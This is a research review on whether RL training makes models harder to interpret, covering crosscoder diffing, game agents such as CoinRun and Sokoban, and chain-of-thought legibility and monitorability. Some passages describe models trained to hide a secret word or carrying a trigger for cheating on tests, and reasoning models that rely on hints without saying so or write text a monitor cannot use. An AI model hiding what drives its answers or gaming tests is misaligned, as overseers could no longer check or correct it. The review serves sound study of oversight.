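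Rare changes are especially easy to miss. A new behaviour that affects a handful of tokens adds almost nothing to the total rebuilding error, so a crosscoder has little reason to spend a feature on it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that looks only at the difference between the models:

delta loss = ‖(a(tuned) − a(base)) − sum over non-shared features of f × (d(tuned) − d(base))‖²

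The crosscoder now has to explain what changed without using the features it has set aside as shared. Kassem and colleagues also trained it partly on the two models' answers to the same prompts, where the effects of tuning should be easier to see.

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on 10 models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, each with a known change. One had learned the false fact that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and another had learned to hide a secret word. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature tied to the change in all 10 models, compared with 6 and 4 for two older designs. When it was given two identical models, every score for the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so it didn't report false differences.

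Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK crosscoders, one of the older designs that missed several of these changes. They found no new features in an RL-tuned model, but the model could still have a small change that matters a lot, such as a trigger for cheating on one kind of test. Delta-Crosscoder might find such a change, but its 10 test models all came from narrow fine-tuning, not RL on reasoning problems.

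The dictionary may not capture some differences between the models. Minder and colleagues put the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from the normal ones. They then replaced the part of those activations that the dictionary could express with the chat model's version. This closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, but only 59% over full answers. Swapping in only the leftover error, the part that the dictionary had failed to rebuild, closed slightly more of the gap over full answers. Reasoning models write long answers, so most of their output comes after the first few tokens, where the dictionary captured less of the difference.

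The features a crosscoder finds also depend on the text and layer used to train it. Shi et al. and Yu et al. each trained their crosscoders on one middle layer, using a mixture of general text and reasoning written by other models. If RL creates a feature that is active only in situations that arise from the model's own behavior during rollouts, that text may contain few examples of it.

Even a feature that passes these tests may not be new. Barez and colleagues point out that the direction of an old feature can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods can't tell this apart from a new feature. They advise treating every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. A different method, from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, helps separate features that changed because of the new model from those that changed because of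 the new text. It starts with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and fine-tunes its dictionary in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately.

### How long a catalogue of features stays accurate

A catalogue of features records what each feature represents and when the model uses it. These two kinds of information may become outdated at different rates.

The features' meanings seem fairly durable. Yu and colleagues trained a crosscoder before the short round of SFT, then applied it unchanged to the student afterwards. It explained 75.6% of the variation in the new activations, compared with 75.5% for the original student. This directly tests whether a catalogue of features goes out of date, though for light SFT and not for RL. RL-tuned models have few new features, which suggests that a catalogue could also stay valid after RL, provided that the directions of its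 features don't rotate much.

Information about when a feature fires is likely to go out of date sooner than information about whether it exists. After distillation from the RL-tuned teacher, about 12% of the features active on a typical token were different, even though most features fired about as often overall. A developer who found a feature for recognising tests before RL could reasonably expect it to exist afterwards, but would need to recheck which inputs activate it. If Shi and colleagues are right that the most important features keep changing during training, a list of them made halfway through a run is a poor guide to which ones matter at the end.

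There is less evidence about opacity. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. If RL added many such features, the later model would be harder to interpret too. But the crosscoder itself causes at least part of this difficulty. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the older crosscoder's faults most affected the exclusive features that were hardest to interpret, and the exclusive features from the BatchTopK version were easy to interpret.

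Yu and colleagues' measurements also give a rough check on opacity. Their crosscoder explained 81.6% of the variation in the original student's activations and 81.1% in the RL-tuned teacher's, so RL had barely made the activations harder to reconstruct. This is mildly reassuring, but a good reconstruction score doesn't mean that a person can understand the features, and the unexplained 19% could include whatever matters most. A full test of opacity would also require training a new dictionary on each model, which Yu and colleagues did not do.

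All of these RL results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, trained mostly on mathematics. Shi and colleagues made one pass through their problems, roughly 370 batches, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, trained for 10,400 steps. Changes that look limited after a few hundred steps could keep accumulating over a month of training, or they could level off. Which happens depends largely on whether the turnover Shi and colleagues saw is real, which their five separate crosscoders can't show.

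## Agents trained from scratch on games

All the models in those comparisons had learned from human text before RL began, so RL could build on existing features. An agent that learns a game from random weights starts without such features and never imitates a person, so any human concept it contains came from training on reward. Researchers can also follow a small agent through a whole training run, which is rarely possible with a large language model.

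This line of research is older than reasoning models. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers, most of which try to explain either an agent's whole policy (175 works) or a single action (89). Only 11 explain a sequence of actions. Few papers tested their explanations on users, and the field has no agreed way to compare methods.

### Heat maps of the screen

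One popular tool is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the agent's view of the game. A common way to make one is to blur one small patch of the picture at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes. The map is brightest where blurring changes the output most.

Saliency maps can suggest explanations of an agent's behavior that fail when tested. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps can light up around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this explanation in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by mirroring the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side. If the explanation were right, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and kept its pattern and strength. Both changed, even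 when the researchers also mirrored the ball and paddle.

Atrey and colleagues also searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They concluded that the maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but don't confirm them. According to Saulières, most methods that explain an action by the importance of its inputs still use saliency maps.

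### Objects inside the CoinRun agent

In a 2020 study of the platform game CoinRun, researchers went further by editing the agent's network to check their explanations. The agent has to dodge enemies and buzzsaws in randomly generated levels to reach a coin at the far end. Its network had only five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. After about 2 billion time steps of training, the agent failed roughly 1 level in 200.

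Besides choosing actions, the network estimated its chance of finishing the level, known as the value. The researchers used attribution to work out how much each activation in the third layer contributed to this estimate:

attribution of an activation = its size × the average slope of the value with respect to it, as all activations grow together from zero to their actual sizes

Suppose the value were the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The average slope is 1.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the full value of 6.

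The layer had 32 channels, each holding the output of one detector across the whole picture. The researchers made the attributions readable with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. They then looked at the game frames where each pattern was strongest. Some patterns corresponded to coins, others to buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

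To check the buzzsaw pattern, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer receive it. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for left-moving enemies raised the failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. These results are much stronger evidence than a heat map. However, when the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaws ended 32.2% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the analysis had missed.

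Finding a coin detector doesn't show what the agent is trying to reach. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level. When other researchers later moved it, agents trained on the original game often ran past it to the end.

Researchers have also applied newer tools to game agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, scores each of an agent's features by how often a human concept is present when the feature is active.

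### Varied levels and readable features

The CoinRun researchers could interpret the network only if it had trained on many different game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually forms features people can understand at some level of abstraction, such as whole objects, when its training examples are varied enough at that level, and not otherwise. An agent that keeps seeing the same 100 game levels can memorise them, but one that keeps meeting new ones has to recognise objects. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects but draws them in much the same way each time, and the interpretable features were mostly about objects. The researchers had much more trouble interpreting the layers before and after the one with these features.

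They tested the idea by training networks on seven different numbers of game levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged whether eight features from each network made sense. The table shows the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
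| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Each of these networks completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the training reward alone could not have shown which ones people could interpret.

The judging was rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. They described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

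Later work has borrowed the study's methods more than it has tested the hypothesis. For example, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* uses a similar five-layer network to study Heist, a game of keys and doors. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from outside RL. It collected more than 15,000 human responses to features from six image models, and found that general-purpose "foundation" models were less interpretable than ordinary supervised models of the same size. Foundation models usually learn from more varied pictures, so diversity alone probably doesn't guarantee readable features. But the two groups also had different training objectives, which could explain the result. The paper also found no correlation between interpretability and performance, which counts against the idea that better models are bound to be harder to read.

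If the diversity hypothesis holds for language models, a long RL run on a narrow set of problems is more likely to make a model hard to inspect than one that keeps adding new kinds of problems. Testing this would require repeating the CoinRun experiment on language models.

### Chess concepts across AlphaZero's training

The CoinRun table compares finished networks, whereas *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) follows an agent from random weights through 1 million training steps. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead.

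The researchers needed chess concepts that a program could calculate. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for judging things like king safety, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a new linear probe on positions from human games. They scored the probes for numerical concepts with

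r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so a perfect probe gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.

Training a new probe at each checkpoint tests whether the concepts become harder to find, rather than whether old probes stop working. Overall, the concepts became easier to find. Early in training, the probes could barely recover Stockfish's overall score for a position. Their accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 and levelled off at around 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

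Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author, studied games between different checkpoints before he saw these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material (what the pieces are worth), and that the version at 64,000 was better at king safety than the one at 32,000. The measurements showed a similar order. At about 16,000 steps, material began to predict the network's own estimate of who was winning, and from 32,000, king safety and mobility did too.

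After about 100,000 training steps, the probes had more trouble recovering Stockfish's measure of material imbalance from the later layers. In well-trained networks, threats were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in intermediate steps, then either discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. An inspector who looked only at the last layer would miss this information.

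*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline with depth in another chess network, and takes it as evidence of a trade-off between interpretability and performance. But showing such a trade-off requires comparing weaker and stronger networks, and this decline is across the layers of a single network.

A bigger limitation is that the probes could find only concepts that people already had. The results show that AlphaZero came to contain a lot of human chess knowledge, but not that people could understand a growing share of the network. Accuracy on Stockfish's score levelled off more than 850,000 steps before training ended, and the probes would mostly miss anything AlphaZero learned in that time that was new to human players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's activations, with help from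 its training history, and taught them to four leading grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters got better at solving positions of the same kind. So people can learn concepts that are missing from human chess, although this method found only some of AlphaZero's concepts.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers introduced an agent that seemed to plan ahead, because it solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move. But they hadn't given it a planning algorithm or a model of the game, and it might have been relying on rules of thumb.

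Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the agent's plans in its activations. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Together, the predictions usually traced routes from the boxes to the targets. A second probe did the same for the agent's own steps. They then added the vectors the probes had learned to the activations, to try to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were only 27.8% and 4.1%.

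The plans also became easier to read as the agent learned to use them. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million, and trained new probes on each. At checkpoints where the probes were more accurate, giving the agent five steps to think let it solve more extra levels. These checkpoints cover only the first fifth of the 250-million-move training run.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe to predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Another probe predicted the agent's own steps fairly well. But editing the activations along that probe's directions changed the agent's action as intended only 7.1% of the time, against 49.3% for the box probe. A probe can evidently read information that the network hardly uses, so accurate prediction isn't enough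 to show what the network relies on. The researchers found no sign that the agent compared several complete plans and chose the best, but they had low confidence in this result.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of the mechanism in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 channels by hand and could label 75. Many channels can be read without a probe, because a high number at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The weights extend the planned routes a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, and where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

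To test this account, the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times larger, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four other networks, trained from different random starts, contained the same kinds of mechanism.

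The agent lost 0.1 points per move during training, and it prefers short routes because they tend to connect first. The strength of a route in these channels doesn't measure its length. The reward specified what the agent should prefer but not how the network should compute it, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

This explanation of the Sokoban network is about as thorough as any for a network trained by RL, and it came six years after the agent was introduced. The network has 1.29 million weights, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has about 520,000 times as many. The Sokoban network also keeps a separate set of activations for every square of the board, so researchers knew where to look, whereas a language model has no comparable layout.

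Even a correct account of an algorithm inside a network may not predict the network's behaviour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override its look-ahead.

### Replacing the network with a readable policy

Some researchers skip the network's internals and train a simpler policy to copy its behaviour. This is called distillation, and the copy is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A standard recipe goes like this:

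1. Let the network play, and record each situation together with the action it chose.
2. Fit a small tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.
4. Add the new examples, fit the tree again and repeat.

The third step matters because a tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the network would never have reached. VIPER, a well-known version, also weights each situation by the difference in value between its best and worst actions. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 2, the weight is 8, but if the worst is worth 9.5, the weight is only 0.5 because the choice hardly matters. As Saulières explains, researchers can then check the tree for properties such as never losing at the video game Pong.

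Simplifying a policy can reveal flaws that a high score hides. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), researchers shrank a Pong network during training to just 37 weights, and it still scored a perfect 21. With so few weights, they could see that the network relied on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. This known flaw would have been easy to miss in the full-sized network because the shortcut works perfectly against that opponent.

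A distilled copy is evidence about the network only where the two agree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures this agreement as fidelity, the percentage of situations in which both choose the same action. Even at 99% fidelity, if disagreements were independent, the chance of agreeing on 100 actions in a row would be only 0.99^100, or about 37%.

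Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made about 40,000 distilled policies to find out how much performance people have to give up for readability (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025). Because user studies are expensive, they proposed using the time a computer takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in memory to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, because optimised software hides the difference between large and small policies.

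Trees did better on time because choosing an action means following only one branch, but a small neural network could take up less memory than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Trees also did better in earlier user studies. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people worked out a tree's actions faster and more accurately than a neural network's.

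The trade-off between interpretability and performance depended on the game. On a simulated moon landing, the best compromise was a small neural network. On Pong it was a tree, and very complicated policies did worse. None of the distilled policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game that describes each situation with 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy would take to simulate, which makes it less likely that a language model could be distilled into something readable.

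Measuring the work needed to simulate a model also can't reveal the kind of opacity that RL might cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so computing one token by hand, at one multiplication per second, would take around 1,200 years. RL changes neither the number of weights used per token nor the size of the model, so Kohler and colleagues' two measures would give almost the same result before and after training, except that longer answers would take more work to simulate. The CoinRun networks were also all the same size, yet the share of features that people could interpret ranged from 13% to 85%.

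## Written reasoning when only the final answer is rewarded

An outcome-based reward gives the same score to any chain of thought that leads to the right answer, whether it is written in clear English, a mixture of two languages or a private shorthand. The reward therefore doesn't favor readable text, even though the chain of thought looks like the easiest part of a reasoning model to inspect because reading it takes no probe, dictionary or distilled copy.

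Rewarding only the final answer can still change the written reasoning. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, 8 in English only and 8 in a mixture of English and Chinese. It gets 4 of the English attempts right and 6 of the mixed ones. Under GRPO, the English attempts have an average advantage of about −0.26 and the mixed ones about +0.26, so training makes mixing more likely, although nobody asked for it. If both styles did equally well, the reward would favour neither on average, but the style could still drift by chance.

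Two things help keep the written reasoning in ordinary language. One is the KL penalty, which had little effect in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. The other is pretraining, which Korbak and colleagues argue gives models a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use written reasoning much as people use language. Training on human-written or human-judged text reinforces this tendency, but outcome-based RL doesn't. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted away from legible English after fine-tuning on outcome-based rewards.

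They also explain why a model would put useful reasoning in the text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. Even on hard tasks, the design doesn't force the words to keep their usual meanings.

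### Legible, important, verifiable

Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has if it has 7 boxes of 12 pens and 5 pens are missing. The answer is 79, and the model could write many different things before giving it.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow the text. "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79" is legible to almost anyone. "Seven 箱, 84, minus 5, 79" is fully legible only to someone who knows that 箱 means "box".

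Written reasoning has causal importance if changing the text changes the answer. A researcher could replace 84 with 94 in the text and let the model continue. If the model now answers 89, it is using the text. If it still answers 79, it may have reached the answer without the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

Verifiability is whether the text supports the answer, so that someone else could get from one to the other. "I'll find the total and then subtract the missing pens" is legible but not verifiable, because it leaves out the numbers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar property "coverage", meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output.

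A text can have one of these properties without the others. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes wrote coherent-looking arguments for answering yes to both. Someone who read only one argument might see nothing wrong.

Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines whether a weaker model can follow a stronger one's reasoning, which matters because developers may use cheap models as monitors.

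### Mixed languages

Guo and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. They suspect it mixed them because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000, so a list of telltale phrases drawn up at step 4,000 would have been out of date by the end.

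To study language mixing, Guo and colleagues ran RL on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The model mixed languages more in its reasoning as training went on. Adding a reward for consistent language stopped the increase, left the mathematics score about the same, and slightly lowered the coding score. Most of the mixing in this model evidently wasn't needed to get the answers right.

DeepSeek-R1, the later model, is weaker evidence about how outcome-based reward affects text, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on reasoning in a conversational style before its RL stage. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in that style, and a language model rewrote more. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's lively first-person style mainly reflects their design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

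Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the training stage that causes language mixing. They gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The table shows how often the models switched language, not counting formulas, when the question was in Chinese.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
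|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes outcome-based RL | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | includes outcome-based RL | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | outcome-based RL only | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL, with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |

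When the question was in English, none of these models switched on more than 0.6% of problems.

The Qwen models fit the theory well. Training on human-written and human-judged text suppressed mixing, and mixing returned with outcome-based RL. R1-Zero doesn't fit, because it mixed less than R1, even though R1 was trained with a reward against mixing. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. They also caution that the released models differ in more than their RL stage.

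Li and colleagues then followed one small model through RL, using English questions. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At the start, mixed responses scored 0.44 on average, against 0.28 for responses in one language, so GRPO would reinforce mixing. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, but the model still went on to mix languages in every response. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have been measured on only 64 responses.

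Forbidding QwQ-32B-Preview to write English when it answered Chinese questions lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 problems but raised it on 118 questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues also compared the model's answers with and without individual language switches, some of which they forced. Of 8,787 switches in one set, 7,122 made no difference to whether the answer was right, 894 helped and 771 hurt. Some switches have an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

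*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages mostly in their reasoning, while their answers stayed closer to the language of the question. This is what one would expect if only the answer earned a reward. Models also mixed languages more on harder tasks. *x1* (2026) found that responses with more mixing had a slightly higher net benefit than those with less (0.26% against 0.21% on one mathematics test), but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion about why models mix languages.

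### Gibberish

A bilingual person or another language model can read a mixture of English and Chinese. Text that nobody can read would be a more serious problem, but small open models have so far produced little unreadable text that helps them reach an answer.

*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes a project from a research mentorship programme in which researchers tried to produce illegible reasoning. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, mostly with GRPO and five attempts per question. They had the most success with a bonus for unpredictable text and a sampling temperature of 1.5, raised to make the choice of each token more random. The smaller model then filled its reasoning with stray words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy rose or held steady. In the same set-up, few or no stray words appeared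 at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus.

The stray words didn't seem to help. The reasoning between them was coherent, and the steps needed for the answer were still in plain language. The researchers also reversed the KL penalty, so that the model received more reward for moving away from its starting point. It often solved the problem legibly and then added a long string of repeated punctuation, which was an easy way to increase that difference. Attempts to force a shorthand by rewarding short answers also failed. In one run, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the remaining text was still mostly legible.

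The experiments used small models and fairly short runs, with the temperature deliberately set unrealistically high. They still show that illegible text can appear during RL without being useful.

Gibberish in a model's reasoning can have a cause other than training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated an earlier test of DeepSeek-R1 in which much of the reasoning was nonsense. The new test used the same code and the same 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, but ran the model through a different hosting company. A language model graded the text for illegibility, and the average score was about 2.3. No response scored above 5, and even the three that scored 5 were readable. The model also answered more questions correctly than in the earlier test, especially where the earlier text had been worst. The first host had probably been running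 a damaged version of the model. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, although researchers have observed it in some of OpenAI's models.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A legible chain of thought is little use to an inspector if the model would give the same answer without it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether RL makes a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problems. The model could already follow instructions but had no earlier training in long reasoning.

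To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once:

causal importance = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

Here p(k) is the probability the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p(T) is the probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 when measured in bits. A score near 0 means the model gave its answer about the same probability before it wrote anything as it did at the end.

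To measure verifiability, they deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to a verifier model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The text scored 1 if the verifier gave the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For the pens problem, "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 =" would score 1. "I'll find the total and then subtract the missing pens" would score 0, because the verifier has no numbers without the question.

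Causal importance fell during RL on 19 of the 40 tasks, and verifiability fell on 17. On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping grids of numbers, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

The causal score can be low even when the model needed some of its written reasoning to reach the answer. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its text and uses the rest to check it, the score is only about 0.1. At the end of training, 18 tasks scored below 0.1, but the score alone can't show that the text had no effect on the answer in all of them.

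Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues got better evidence by training a second set of models in the same way but making them answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with low scores on both measures (under 0.15), the model without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was ahead by 18 points. In the first group, RL had improved the answers without the help of written reasoning, so an inspector who read that reasoning would find out little about what the model had learned.

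When the model's reasoning on a task was verifiable before RL, it tended to stay that way, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between the scores before and after. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, verifiability after RL was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without this step, and causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Adding a reward for either property also worked, but it requires grading the reasoning itself.

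### Gains that come early

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a more favourable effect. They trained two small reasoning models with outcome-based rewards and tested whether an observer could tell from the chain of thought what had influenced the answer. In most tests they slipped a hint into the question. Another language model then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had played a part. The score was

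monitorability = share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that flags 60% of the cases with a real influence and clears 90% of the others scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A monitor that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitorability usually rose during the first 300 steps, by 0.06 to 0.17 depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11, then lowered it by 0.04. Gains were largest with data that required the model to follow detailed instructions and with mixtures of several subjects. Better task performance didn't reliably come with better monitorability.

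Xiong and colleagues ran two further experiments on the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights. In the first, average monitorability ended at 0.36 when the model could write up to 4,096 tokens per attempt during training, and at 0.29 when the limit was 8,192, although the model solved slightly more problems with the higher limit. In the second, monitorability ended at 0.39 after training on easy problems and at 0.21 after training on hard ones. They think the hard problems produced too few correct answers for RL to settle on a consistent way of reasoning, so training on them may have failed to raise monitorability rather than lowered it.

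The reason for the early gains is less encouraging, because the answers of checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to attend more to the question and less to the reasoning. These checkpoints also tended to write more predictable text, and their reasoning attended more to the question too. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by staying close to the prompt while its reasoning has little effect on its answer. To check this, they altered the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed accordingly. The results agreed well with the monitorability scores in the larger model but unevenly in the smaller one.

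### Why the studies disagree

The two 2026 papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they started from different kinds of model. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long reasoning from examples before RL began. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' model hadn't, and its reasoning became much more useful once they added a few dozen examples. RL may preserve or sharpen good reasoning habits that SFT has already established, but do little to create them.

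Written reasoning is probably most informative on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the model can solve only by writing out the steps. If a task is easy enough for the model to answer at once, the reasoning may play no part in reaching the answer, as in many of the 40 puzzle tasks. Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument implies that the text should matter more on harder tasks, but Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test problems. They suggest that when a model cannot solve a problem itself, it may rely on a hint without saying so.

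A study's conclusion also depends on which training steps it covers. Here, there was a clear improvement by step 300 and little change afterward. We can't infer much from either result about R1-Zero, which was trained for 10,400 steps.

The measures also test different things. Planted hints test whether the text reveals an influence, cutting the text short tests whether the answer depends on the text, and a legibility grader assesses only the writing. The same RL run could improve results on the first test and worsen them on the second. Even a legibility score can combine several qualities. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* instructed its grader to consider grammar, length and whether the text was in English, so flawless reasoning in Chinese could get a poor score.

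### Drift or useful shorthand

Strange text could be harmless drift, which a developer could train away with little loss in performance. It could also be a shorthand that helps the model, in which case RL would keep restoring it and banning it would make the model worse.

Deleting the strange parts of a model's reasoning and letting it continue is not a clean test of whether those parts matter. The edited text is unlike anything the model normally writes, so accuracy might fall even if the deleted words meant nothing. Li and colleagues recognise that their ban on English has the same problem, because it also blocks stock phrases that the model is used to writing.

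*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* proposes a better test, based on a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger:

1. Collect the RL-trained model's responses, including the strange text.
2. Make a second set with the strange text deleted.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the original model on each set.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

If the copy trained on the unedited responses does better than the copy trained on the edited ones, the strange text contained something useful. If the two copies do equally well, the strange text was drift. Each copy learns the style it will use, so neither has to continue from unfamiliar text.

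A developer also needs to know whether legible reasoning would work as well. In the discussion of the repeated R1 test, nostalgebraist distinguishes reasoning that is worse than the model's best legible reasoning from reasoning that is worse than none at all. Illegible reasoning could be better than none and still be unnecessary. To test this, a developer could sample many responses and compare the accuracy of the legible ones with that of the rest. DeepSeek made a similar comparison during training by adding a language reward, and the more legible reasoning reduced coding performance only slightly.

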